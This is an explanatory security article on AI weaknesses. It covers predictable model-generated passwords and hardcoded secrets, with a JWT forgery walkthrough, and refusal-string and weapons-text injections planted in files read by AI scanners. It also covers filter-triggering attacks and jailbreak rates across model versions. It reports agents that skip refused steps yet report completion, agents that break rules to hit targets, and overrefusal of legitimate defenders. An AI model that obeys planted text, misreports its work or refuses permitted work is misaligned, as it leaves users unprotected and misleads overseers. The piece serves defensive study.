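Raising the temperature does little when one token scores far above the others. A model gives each possible token a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. If two tokens' scores differ by g, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one are e^(g/T) to one, where T is the temperature. A gap of 14 gives odds of about 1.2 million to one at a temperature of 1, and still about 1,100 to one at a temperature of 2.

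Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found gaps of that size in GPT-4o, an older model. They told it to choose one of two options 70% of the time and the other 30%, and it chose the first in all 200 attempts. Undoing a gap of 14 would take a temperature of nearly 17, but the API allows at most 2. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model answered 42 in 78% of attempts. When they told it not to pick 42, it answered 37 52% of the time.

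Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tested temperatures as high as 10 and still found answers that failed tests of randomness. Many answers also no longer followed the requested format.

Part of the habit seems to come from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. When Gu and colleagues asked one small model for a random digit, the assistant version put 66% of its probability on a single digit, while the version from before that training gave each digit between 5% and 14%. Jang and colleagues compared successive training stages of another model and found that its choices moved further from the requested probabilities at every stage. A supplier could probably train a model to use a random number generator for passwords, but general improvements to the model may not make its own choices more random.

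People usually ask for passwords one at a time, and models are especially bad at producing random values when each request comes in a separate conversation. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) tested whether 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could produce numbers following 15 standard probability distributions. When each number came from a separate request, ten of the models failed on all 15. The models did somewhat better when they wrote 1,000 numbers in one answer, because they could vary each number based on the ones they had already written.

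The weakness affects any defence that needs a model to be unpredictable. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to act as a security patrol and inspect one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. If the patrol were truly random, an attack on any one server would succeed 75% of the time. An attacker who had watched the models' choices and attacked the server they inspected least would succeed between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time.

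### Secrets in generated applications

Web applications contain other secrets besides users' passwords, and a model that writes the whole application often fills these in too. *Security issues in vibe-coded web applications* (2025), from the security company Invicti, examined 20,656 applications that a researcher there had generated with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models. The prompts varied the theme and technology, and asked for applications ready for real use.

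Each model had its own set of secrets that it reused across applications. The string `supersecretkey` appeared in 1,182 of the applications, or 5.7%, and several models used it. GPT-5's most common secret was `supersecretjwt`. The models also reused login details, such as an administrator's account at example.com with the password "password".

The signing key is often the most damaging of these to lose. When a user logs in, many applications send the browser a signed pass, known as a JSON Web Token, that contains the user's identity and role. The application computes the signature from these contents and the secret signing key. On each later request, it checks the signature and accepts the contents if the signature is valid. The key is needed to create a valid pass but not to read one.

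A researcher at Invicti demonstrated the attack on a restaurant ordering application that GPT-5 had written. The researcher logged in as an ordinary customer, decoded the pass, changed the role from customer to administrator and signed it again with the key that GPT-5 generates most often. Putting the forged pass into the browser's storage gave the researcher access to the application's administration pages.

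This attack doesn't require guessing anyone's password. Limiting login attempts doesn't stop it either, because an attacker with one genuine pass can test any number of possible keys on their own computer. A key is correct if it reproduces the pass's signature. Invicti has since added this check to its commercial scanner, using a list of the secrets that models tend to reuse.

The 5.7% figure covers undeployed applications generated for research. Invicti also counted the string wherever it appeared, even when it was not a signing key. A careful developer would replace it before launch. The researcher examined only a few dozen applications by hand. The code was otherwise better than the researcher expected, with fewer of the classic flaws that let attackers tamper with database queries.

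Invicti attributes the repeated secrets to training data, which contains many examples of code with passwords written into it. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) suggests that models' attempts to deliver code that runs immediately also contribute. Models fill in a value where human answers on programming sites tend to leave the secret for the reader to supply. The problem continued with coding agents later in 2026. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classified 170 hidden security failures in agents' work and found that ten (5.9%) were secrets written directly into the code.

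### Agents that could use a proper generator

A coding agent can produce a strong password with one command, but Irregular found that a single word in the request can affect whether it does. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually ran a proper generator when asked to "generate" a password, but made one up itself when asked to "suggest" one. Google's Gemini-CLI showed the same difference.

In real projects, developers often don't mention passwords. In Irregular's tests, some agents often generated a password properly when asked to set up a "secure" database server, but sometimes made one up when asked to set up a database server and then configure its main user. Irregular did not publish rates for these behaviours.

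*LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords* (2026), a post on Schneier's blog, calls Irregular's results unsurprising but warns that autonomous agents will create accounts. In Irregular's example, OpenAI's Atlas browser made up a password while registering a user on a website. People may never look at such a password, so they may not notice that it resembles others.

### When a guess is worth making

Irregular's estimates leave out the defences that slow guessing down. Most services store a hash of each password, a value that is easy to compute from the password but hard to reverse. An attacker who steals the hashes can test guesses offline as fast as the hashing method allows, so good services choose a slow one. An attacker without the hashes has to use the login page, which may block them after a few attempts.

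With guessing speeds invented for illustration, the time needed to try every possibility would be:

| Situation | Guesses allowed | 20 bits | 27 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen hashes, fast method | 1 billion per second | 0.001 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| Stolen hashes, slow method | 10 per second | 29 hours | 155 days |
| Login page with a limit | 10 per hour | 12 years | 1,500 years |

The last row holds only if all the possibilities are equally likely. An attacker who knows which password a model generates most often can try it once on each of many accounts without reaching the limit on any of them. If 1,000 people had each used a password generated by Claude as in Irregular's test, one guess per account would open about 360 accounts.

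That calculation depends on the attacker knowing which model people used and roughly what they asked. GitGuardian, which looks for leaked secrets in public code, repeated the test with 200 passwords from each of 40 models. It reports that passwords from Claude Opus models always began with a lower-case letter, whereas most of those in Irregular's test began with a capital. The most common passwords therefore probably change with the wording or settings, and an attacker would need a separate list for each common situation. The passwords Irregular found in agents' code also look different from those in its chat tests, since some contain only letters and digits.

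### Retests and real passwords

GitGuardian ran a larger test and found the problem in many more than three models. Only 35% of the 200 passwords from Claude Opus 4.6 were distinct, compared with 50% to 60% for open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The GPT-5 models never repeated a whole password but did repeat parts. Llama 3.3 put the same six-character sequence in 96% of its passwords. Some shorter sequences appeared in passwords from several suppliers' models, so an attacker could reuse some work across suppliers.

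GitGuardian then built statistical models of these patterns and applied them to 34 million passwords that appeared on GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. GitGuardian flagged about 28,000 of them, fewer than one in a thousand, as generated by a language model, and concludes that the problem is "not widespread". Some of the flagged passwords were in database settings, and some were in code that an agent had submitted.

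This count could be too high or too low, because nobody can confirm where most of the flagged passwords came from and the conservative thresholds will have missed others. Passwords in public code are also a poor sample of those protecting private accounts. Still, the count is the best available evidence of how common model-generated passwords are, and it suggests that an attacker trying them on random accounts would have little success. The same statistical models can produce guesses in order of likelihood, so the attack would be most useful against a target known to rely on one model's code.

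The newest models in these password tests date from early 2026, and nobody has published retests of GPT-6, Claude Fable or Gemini 4. Newer models may call a random number generator more often. One reader of Schneier's blog reported that they could not get Claude Sonnet 4.6 to repeat a password, though the first 50 passwords it generated all began with a capital letter.

No public report describes an attacker breaking in with one of these random-looking passwords. The nearest case is GoBruteforcer, a network of hijacked computers that guesses the passwords of internet servers. Check Point Research (2026) estimates that more than 50,000 servers may be vulnerable to it, and attributes its recent campaigns partly to people copying AI-generated setup examples that contain common usernames and weak default passwords.

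eSecurity Planet's *50,000 Servers Exposed as GoBruteforcer Scales Brute-Force Attacks* reports that the network tries roughly 375 to 600 weak passwords, along with usernames that models often suggest, such as `appuser`. These are ordinary bad passwords, closer to the secrets that Invicti found than to the ones in Irregular's test. According to SecurityWeek, Check Point does not think that GoBruteforcer specifically targets servers set up with AI, only that the wide use of models may help it succeed.

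### Keeping the choice away from the model

Prompting is a poor way to fix this. Jang and colleagues tried several corrections, such as telling GPT-4o about its bias or asking it to reason step by step, and none made its choices match the requested probabilities. Another method asks the model to write a random string, then derive its answer from that string. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the steps from string to answer are opaque and untrustworthy. For passwords, a further problem is that the string comes from the same model.

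Gu and colleagues found that strong models can turn a random number supplied from outside into a properly distributed choice. But software that can supply a secure random number can also generate the password without the model.

Irregular recommends this, and advises companies to enforce it with technical controls rather than written instructions to the agent. It also helps to keep the password itself out of the conversation because, according to GitGuardian, a password in a model's answer has already passed through the supplier's systems and may remain in a log on the developer's machine. An installation program can avoid this by generating a new secret for each deployment and saving it directly where the application will read it.

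A supplier can train its next model to call a generator every time, but this won't change the passwords and keys that earlier models have put into use. Irregular therefore advises security teams to find and replace any that a model may have written.

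## Text that makes a model refuse, used to stop a system

Unlike invented package names and repeated passwords, which are mistakes, a refusal can be what a model's developer intended and still cause a security failure, because many systems now depend on a model finishing its work. Companies use models to sort support tickets, review code before release and look for malware. An attacker who can insert text that makes the model refuse into the tickets, code or files it reads can stop that work.

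A denial-of-service attack stops a service from working. The traditional kind floods a server with traffic from thousands of machines, but a single line of text may be enough to stop a model. This is an easy form of prompt injection because the attacker only needs the model to refuse the planted text, not obey it.

### A test string for Claude

Applications built on Claude often receive each answer a few words at a time, which is called streaming. Since the Claude 4 models, when a filter stops an answer partway through, the application is left with part of the text and a refusal signal. To test that their software handles this, developers would ordinarily have to write a request that breaks Anthropic's rules. As of September 2025, Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals* gave them a long string of characters to use instead, which made Claude refuse whenever they sent it.

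*The Refusal String Attack* (2026) compares the string to the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag by design so that people can test them. The comparison leaves out that an antivirus program sets the EICAR file aside and carries on scanning, whereas Claude stopped work on everything else in the same request.

The filter also responded when someone other than the developer supplied the string. Frichette lists places an attacker could put it, including web forms, support tickets, wiki pages, error logs and chats that several people share. Anyone who could write to one of these could stop a Claude-based feature that read it, without breaking into anything. *The Refusal String Attack* describes a case from March 2026 where somebody put the string on the Wikipedia discussion page of an AI agent. The agent ran on a schedule, and every run that fetched the page stopped at that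 point.

Some people used the string defensively. Aphyr, a blogger tired of AI-generated spam, added it to every page of a website to keep Claude away. The string was less reliable for this than the documentation might suggest. In Aphyr's tests, it worked only when the page marked it as code, and Claude often read a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the new one.

### Why the stoppage persisted

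A chat application normally sends the whole conversation to the model again with each new message, because the model keeps no memory between requests. Once the test string was in the conversation, every later request contained it, so a user could ask about something unrelated and still get a refusal. Anthropic's instructions warned developers about this and told them to remove the message containing the string or clear the history.

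Frichette points out that if an application saves conversations and reloads them later, one entry containing text that makes the model refuse can block all future requests until a member of staff deletes it. In a shared chat, one participant could stop the assistant for everyone.

Sometimes people plant the string to stop a model from checking their own behaviour. Frichette gives the example of a customer who puts it in their messages so that an automated compliance checker can't review them. Olejnik, in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches*, describes a similar weakness in automated audits. In many of these audits, a model first reads a document and decides which checks to run on it. If the document contains the string, the model stops before choosing any checks, and the record can look as if the audit finished normally.

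Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched this behaviour by May 2026, and the string no longer appears in its instructions. But the filters the string was meant to test are still running, and other text can still trigger them.

### Weapons text in malicious packages

In June 2026, Socket, the security company that assessed the invented npm names, found malware that seemed to exploit refusals without any special string. Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* describes a series of attacks on the package registries PyPI and npm. The malicious packages steal credentials from developers' machines, including cloud keys and package-publishing tokens. The attackers can then use the tokens to publish more malicious packages.

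The security company Endor Labs examined some of the same files. Raj (2026), in *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens*, reports that on 8 June the attackers released malicious versions of six genuine research packages in under a minute. Each contained a JavaScript file of more than five megabytes. The first 99 lines were a comment, which is text for human readers that the computer skips when it runs the program. The malicious code was all on line 101.

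The attackers wrote the comment to look like a classified briefing. In it, they told any model reading it to ignore its safety rules, then asked for instructions for making biological and nuclear weapons. They presumably had no interest in the answer. Socket thinks they were targeting scanners that feed the beginning of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted. In a weak scanner, according to Socket, the comment could make the model refuse, confuse it, or lead to a verdict before the model reached the malware. Socket also stresses that traditional detection methods still work, since most of them look for patterns in the code or monitor what it does when it runs.

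Socket counted 471 affected package releases across the wider series of attacks, but didn't say how many contained the comment. At least one didn't, because it had no JavaScript file of its own and searched the victim's machine for one that another package might have installed.

Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes an earlier attempt to manipulate AI scanners. A malware sample from June 2025 contained an instruction to ignore previous orders and report that no malware was present. The researchers tested it on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the instruction. A model that has learned to disregard strangers' instructions may still stop when it reads a request for help with a weapon, because it is also trained to decline such requests.

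### GuardBreaker

ESET, a Slovak security company, later found a simpler version in an attack on a target in Ukraine. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned hacking group, had written a short script that downloads MATCHBOIL, a program that only this group uses to install further malware. The group had put a request for help building a nuclear weapon in one of the script's comments. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker.

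According to Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware*, UAC-0099 usually attacks transport and energy organisations and has passed access to its victims on to Sandworm, a hacking unit linked to Russian military intelligence. ESET takes the comment as a sign that the group expected its target to use an AI system for defence. This fits with the group's recent malware, which has also checked whether well-known analysis tools were running. But ESET doesn't report that the target used an AI scanner or that any scanner stopped.

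### Whether any scanner stopped

No public report names a scanner that refused to analyse the June packages or the UAC-0099 script because of these comments. *A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis* (2026) doesn't identify one either, despite its title. Its closest example is an experiment by the security company CrowdStrike, in which injected text made Google's gemini-cli overlook a program's malicious intent. In that case, the model continued working and reached the wrong conclusion instead of refusing.

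The comment didn't hide the six research packages from everyone. Endor Labs had them quarantined within 30 minutes, and one obvious warning sign was that the attackers had uploaded them with a JavaScript tool that Python developers don't use for publishing. Even so, Raj reports that stolen data began to appear in the attackers' GitHub account about 20 minutes after publication. Nobody has shown whether any victims relied on an AI scanner.

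Socket's own AI scanner analysed a package from the same series of attacks, but this was the package without a JavaScript file, so the comment wasn't there to interfere.

The closest thing to a direct test suggests that weapons text in a comment may be a poor way to stop a recent model. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) put various misleading material into a harmless JavaScript program and asked Claude Opus 4.6 to analyse it. Text about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons had no effect. The model recognised it as unused code or an attempted prompt injection and continued the analysis.

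Functions that looked like working malware had much more effect. Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 both refused in all three runs when the program contained these functions in readable form. The wording of the request also mattered. In another test, Opus 4.6 never refused to untangle a disguised program that contained no malware, but it refused all five times when the request presented the same job as security work.

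These are small numbers from one developer's models, and Guzmán Lorenzo tried the weapons text only once in each form. Still, the results raise the possibility that ordinary malicious code causes more refusals than text planted for the purpose. If so, some malware authors could stop a scanner without trying to.

Other researchers have caused refusals to protect code from copying. *Acoda* (Rao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that disguises source code without changing what the code does. Some of the changes are meant to trigger a model's safety training, and others to mislead the model or cut its answer short. The program tests many combinations, keeps the most effective and varies them again. It defeated analysis in up to 70% of attempts across seven models. That figure can't be used to predict how often a current scanner would refuse, because it includes misreadings as well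 as refusals, and the models included GPT-4o, which was already old by 2026.

### Attacks that cause false alarms

Most research on safety filters looks for harmful requests that a filter misses. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied whether an attacker could at will make a filter block harmless requests.

In the main scenario, the attacker has changed a template on the victim's computer, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in the chat software or by persuading the victim to download a tampered one. The software then adds a short piece of text to everything the victim types. The attacker wants that text to make the filter block every request while looking innocent to anyone who opens the template.

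The researchers' program starts with an openly harmful request, which the filter blocks. It then repeatedly replaces or deletes tokens and scores each new version. A version scores well if it is short, is far in meaning from the original, and is likely to make the filter label harmless requests containing it as unsafe. After many rounds, the result is usually a short string of near-nonsense that the filter still flags as unsafe.

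About 30 characters of text were enough to make Llama Guard 3, a filter that Meta publishes for download, block more than 97% of harmless requests. The program had a copy of the filter, so it could calculate which changes to the text would help. Without that access, it got about 85% of requests to Llama Guard 3 blocked and fewer than 16% of requests to GPT-4o, which the researchers tested as a model that refuses requests itself.

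Text prepared for one filter sometimes worked on related filters. The strings found with Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2 to block 65.8% of requests, but the rate was only 27.8% for the original Llama Guard and 0.7% for GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that step-by-step reasoning protects models such as GPT-4o from nonsensical text, but GPT-4o isn't usually counted as a reasoning model, so the reason for its resistance is unclear.

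A main model that resists such text also gives no protection if a filter in front of it is easier to trigger. Many applications send each request to a small filter first, and a request that the filter blocks never reaches the main model. An attacker therefore only has to trigger the most sensitive filter to stop the application.

Two results limit what the experiment implies for malware scanners. The attack worked best on short requests, while a scanner often reads long files. It was also weaker when the planted text appeared at a random position instead of always at the end, with success against Llama Guard 3 falling from 98.8% to 83.5%.

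The filters were hard to repair. Zhang and colleagues tried two existing defences, one that randomly changes each request before filtering it and another that adds protective text. Both made the attack less successful, but they left the filter catching fewer than 30% of the requests it should block and wrongly blocking more than 10% of harmless ones.

### What a missing answer counts as

The damage from a refusal depends on what the rest of the system does without an answer. A system fails open if it lets things through when a check doesn't finish, and fails closed if it blocks them. Builders make the same choice for electric door locks, because in a power cut a fire exit should unlock and a bank vault should stay shut.

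A scanner's builder can also send the file to another check. ESET recommends this, arguing that a lack of output should trigger further checks and that no single model should be able to declare code safe. For audits, Olejnik similarly advises recording the assessment as incomplete, retrying it without a language model, and preventing one refusal from stopping the rest of a batch.

Developers can easily and accidentally build a system that fails open. Suppose a program blocks a file if the model's answer contains the word "malicious" and otherwise approves it. A refusal doesn't contain that word, so the program approves the file. It would also approve the file if the model returned no text.

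The way refusals arrive makes this mistake more likely. The current version of Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when a filter stops an answer, the API still reports the request as successful, so monitoring that counts only errors misses the refusal. In a batch of requests, a refused item is marked "succeeded". If the model itself declines, the refusal is ordinary text with no special signal. Anthropic has made some of this easier to handle. Its *Stop reasons* notes that developers using the company's agent toolkit once had to search partial messages for a refusal, but a single field now identifies one.

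Anthropic also advises developers to retry a refused request on another Claude model. That suits a chat service, where an unnecessary refusal annoys a customer. In a scanner, the second model reads the same hostile file and may also refuse.

### A scanner with 10,000 files

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a company's scanner reads 10,000 files a day, of which 20 are malicious. Ten of the malicious files contain text that always makes the model refuse. The model also refuses 100 harmless files by mistake and judges all the others correctly. A second check, if the company uses one, catches 90% of malicious files and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones.

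| How the scanner treats a missing answer | Malicious files let through | Harmless files blocked | Files needing a second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| As safe (fails open) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| As suspicious (fails closed) | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| As a reason for another check | 1 | 2 | 110 |

The first scanner misses half of the malware, and its daily report may show no errors. The second misses none, but it blocks 100 pieces of legitimate work a day, and staff tired of this may start approving blocked files without looking. The third does well on both counts if the company can carry out the checks. A person would need 27.5 hours to review all 110 files at 15 minutes each. An automatic sandbox, a sealed-off machine that runs a file and records what it does, could handle most of them.

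In this example, a refusal is also a useful warning, because about 9% of the refused files are malicious, compared with 0.2% of all files. *A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis* recommends that the scanner log which lines caused the refusal and send the file straight to conventional tools. If those also found something odd, the file would go to the front of the queue for human review.

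The value of the warning depends on how often the model refuses harmless material. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 legitimate requests that students made to three models while defending computer networks in a competition. The models refused or gave evasive answers to 12.2% of all the requests and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. If the scanner in the example refused 34.3% of harmless files, about 3,400 a day would need a second check, and a refused file would be only about one and a half times as likely as an average one to be malicious.

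Those requests were questions about attacks, so harmless files should cause far fewer refusals. The three models also date from 2024. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that the rate of mistaken refusals depends on the combination of model and defence, so a company can't use a figure from a test of another system. It has to run its own scanner on files it knows to be harmless and count the refusals.

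If scanners fail closed, a different attacker could block a legitimate software project's next release by slipping a refusal-triggering comment into it. An attacker could also overload the second check. Adding such comments to 2,000 harmless files would create 500 hours of work for human reviewers at 15 minutes per file, and real malware could wait unnoticed in the queue. This is a good reason to automate the second check and have people review only the files it finds suspicious.

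### Refusal training or careless scanners

The June packages started an argument about who was at fault. John Scott-Railton, a senior researcher at the digital rights group Citizen Lab, blames heavy refusal training. In his view, AI companies have made models so quick to refuse that a few alarming paragraphs can stop a security tool from reading malware.

Campbell and colleagues provide the best evidence for this position, because the models they studied refused defenders even when no attacker was involved. The models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as requests without them. Telling the model that the work was authorised seemed to make refusal more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned permission, but only 13.7% of the same requests when the researchers reworded them to leave it out. Attackers often claim to have permission,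 so the models may have learned to distrust the claim.

The researchers also warn that an agent is less able than a person to recover from a refusal. A person can rephrase the question or do the work by hand, but an agent defending a network may skip the step and report that it has finished.

Others blame scanners that feed hostile text to a model without protection. *A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis* argues that a model is right to refuse a request for weapons instructions in a chat, where the request probably comes from the user. In a scanner, the same words are part of the evidence and the model should report them, but presenting the file as if it were the user's message can lead the model to refuse. A reader's comment under Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) adds that the program that runs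 the code discards comments in the code, while the model reads the whole file, so an attacker can write text that only the model will take into account.

The second explanation fits the June packages better, since a scanner that removed the comments before consulting the model would have removed the bait. It doesn't explain the refusals that Guzmán Lorenzo provoked with malware-like functions, because those functions were part of the code, and a scanner that removed them would have nothing left to examine. A scanner that resists refusal triggers can still be unreliable. *ALIBI* (2026) found that frontier models that usually resist crude injected text can still change their verdict when malware contains a believable cover story.

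In response, OpenAI has offered approved security workers a model that refuses less, and Anthropic lets security workers apply for exemptions. This should reduce the refusals that Campbell and colleagues measured. It will probably help less against planted text, because checking a customer's identity doesn't help the model distinguish the customer's words from text in the file. The comment in the June packages also included requests about biological and nuclear weapons, which permission to do security work is unlikely to cover.

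A supplier therefore can't remove this weakness as easily as Anthropic disabled the test string. Making a model ignore every request for weapons instructions inside a file would help scanners, but attackers could then hide genuine requests in files. The scanner's operator can act sooner by separating untrusted text from instructions and by deciding what happens after a refusal. But separating comments from code requires a different parser for each programming language, and combining the results of several checks requires rules for when they disagree.

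The reason for a refusal can help show whether someone planted text to cause it. Anthropic's API now reports which policy category led a filter to stop an answer. Some "cyber" refusals are normal when a scanner reads malware. But if a filter stops an answer over biological weapons while the scanner is reading a JavaScript package, someone very likely planted the text that triggered it.

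## Model updates that change the behaviour a defence was tested on

A company can test its product against planted text and every other attack it knows, and still lose its protection when the model changes, even if the application's code stays the same. A new version can change which requests the model refuses, how it words its answers, or whether a coding agent makes up a password instead of running a proper generator.

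### How a defence comes to fit one version

Suppose the bank's developers tried to get around their assistant's rule about other people's accounts, and reworded the rule until their attempts failed. The final wording suits the model version they tested, but another version may give it less weight.

The software around a model also comes to depend on that model's behaviour. Code that reads answers is written for one format, and code that handles refusals may search for the phrases the model normally uses to decline. A filter that uses a model to classify text depends on where that version sets the boundary between acceptable and harmful.

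An early study from Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, shows how an update can disrupt systems that rely on a model's earlier behaviour. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. They asked for only code to solve 50 programming problems. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. The June version had started adding marks that format code for display on a web page but stop it from running. When the researchers removed this extra text, 70% of the June answers passed, which showed that the code itself had improved.

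GPT-4 also became more cautious. It directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June. With a popular jailbreak, which is text meant to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse, it answered 78% in March and 31% in June. Without the jailbreak, GPT-3.5 became less cautious, and its rate rose from 2% to 8%. GPT-4's refusals also shrank from a paragraph of explanation to a single short sentence. Software that recognised refusals by words in the longer explanation could have missed the shorter ones.

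Filters can change just as much. For *Chasing Shadows*, a paper from the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Evertz, Risse and colleagues rebuilt a published hate-speech filter that asks GPT-4 a series of questions about each post. The filter caught 82% of the hateful posts in the test with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, 41% with a version from January 2024, and 62% with GPT-4.1. In one example, GPT-4.1 recognised that a post was insulting but did not count it as hate because it did not incite violence or hatred. Better instructions could probably recover some of the loss, but somebody would have to notice it first.

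### Three ways the version can change

A supplier can change the model behind a fixed name without announcing it, or retire a version and force its users to switch to another. A developer can also choose to upgrade.

| Event | What the developer can see | When an attacker can benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent change | Nothing, unless regular tests or monitoring reveal a difference | From the change until the developer notices |
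| Planned upgrade | Both versions, side by side, before the switch | After the switch, if the developer has not repeated the security tests |
| Forced move | A shutdown date and a suggested replacement | Around the published date, if the developer rushes the move or a check stops working |

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a study of how chatbots respond to delusional users, provides a recent example of a silent change. In October 2025, the researchers ran 14 simulated conversations with a model that OpenAI offered as `gpt-5-chat-latest` and compared the results with an August run of the same conversations. In August, harmful behaviours such as encouraging a delusion outweighed helpful ones such as disagreeing with the user by about ten to one. In October, helpful behaviours outweighed harmful ones by a similar margin.

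The sample is small, and nobody in the test was attacking the model. But GPT-4o's results barely changed between the two dates, so a difference in testing methods is a less likely explanation. The word "latest" in the name also indicates that the model behind it can change.

An attacker may notice such a change before the developer does. An attacker who keeps trying the same request will learn as soon as it starts working, while a developer who tested the product at launch may have no reason to test it again. Silent changes can also help defenders, as when Anthropic made a change for every customer at once so that its published test string no longer shut Claude down.

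### The same tests on successive versions

Suppliers usually present a model upgrade as an improvement, and it often does improve security. Companies that sell testing tools tend to publicise the exceptions. In *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety*, Zang reports that one customer's agent resisted 94% of prompt injections with GPT-4o but only 71% with GPT-4.1. Zang plausibly attributes the drop to GPT-4.1 following planted instructions more literally. But the post omits the number of attempts and the customer's test, so it is weak evidence about upgrades in general.

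Several teams have published fuller comparisons. Evertz and colleagues put a secret key in each model's system prompt, told the model to keep it confidential, and tried 1,000 times to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. *INFUSE* (2026) measured how often prompt injections compromised agents. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used a program that evolves new attacks for each model, and ran it three times on each of four generations of Google's open-weight Gemma models.

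Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, started with 7,826 harmful requests. An attacker model disguised each one in two ways, by rewriting it once to make it more persuasive and by trying many versions, guided by the target's replies. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports results from a prompt injection test in which the security company Gray Swan allowed 15 attempts.

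| Source | Versions, oldest first | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evertz and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo, November 2023 and January 2024 | 4.63%, 16.11% |
| Evertz and colleagues | GPT-4o, May, August and November 2024 | 1.01%, 0.10%, 0.20% |
| *INFUSE* | GPT-5, GPT-5.4 | 26.3%, 12.6% |
| *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Gemma 4 | 19.0%, 33.7%, 12.3% |
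| Franco | Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 | 5.76%, 2.72%, 8.19% |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 | 5.5%, 2.0% |

The attacks differ, so the rates are comparable only within a row. Some of the changes within a row are also uncertain. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against the other two models, which may explain part of the increase. Fable 5's rate is low partly because it replied to only 56% of the attempts in the search, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Gemma 3 was the most vulnerable Gemma model in the table in all three runs, but three runs are too few to establish statistical significance.

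The models also have different weaknesses, which the overall rates don't show. In Franco's tests, Opus 4.8 was more easily persuaded to help with ransomware and software exploits, while both Fable models almost never complied. But Fable 5.1 complied in 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation. A company that upgraded from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.1 could therefore become safer or less safe depending on what its product does.

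*Gemini 2.5* (2025), a technical report from Google, similarly reports that Gemini 2.0 resisted two kinds of automated prompt injection better than Gemini 1.5 had, but that its greater ability gave attackers a better tool for writing injections in natural language.

Agents can become less reliable after a model update, even when nobody attacks them. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 40 tasks in which breaking a rule was the easiest way to meet a target. It compared nine newer models with their predecessors. The rate of serious violations fell in five pairs and rose in four, but only two of the changes were too large to be explained by chance, and both were increases. Grok's rate rose from 40.0% to 62.8% between versions 4.1 and 4.20, and GPT's rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between versions 5.1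 and 5.5.

*JailMeter* (2026) provides the best evidence for steady improvement. It tested 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 GPT and Llama models and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer versions. Suppliers are well placed to defend against published methods. OpenAI, for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it checks Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing. Improvement against known attacks is therefore more predictable than improvement against attacks designed for the new version.

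Comparing only the oldest and newest versions can also make progress look smoother than it was. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026), a study of the security of model-written code, found that in three Chinese model families the gap between working code and secure code narrowed overall but widened in intermediate versions. A company that upgraded to one of those versions would have gained little from the overall improvement.

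### What a test result covers

In ordinary software, a programmer can often change one function and leave the rest alone, so testers know where to concentrate. Retraining a model adjusts weights that affect many behaviours at once. Retraining meant to improve coding can also change which requests the model refuses, and nobody can rule this out by reading the list of changes. Security test results for one version therefore don't establish that a defence will work on the next.

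Researchers often fail to record which model version they tested. Evertz and colleagues checked 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024 for nine common pitfalls. Every paper had at least one. The most common was model ambiguity, where a paper gives too little detail to identify the exact model. It affected 53 papers (73.6%) throughout and another nine in part, and none of them discussed it.

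The reviewers also found what they call the surrogate fallacy in 34 papers (47.2%), including 19 that were only partly affected and one likely case. Researchers commit this fallacy when they test one model and apply the result to others without checking. A company does the same if it chooses a supplier's newest model because of a safety test on the previous one, or tests a small, cheap model and deploys a larger one.

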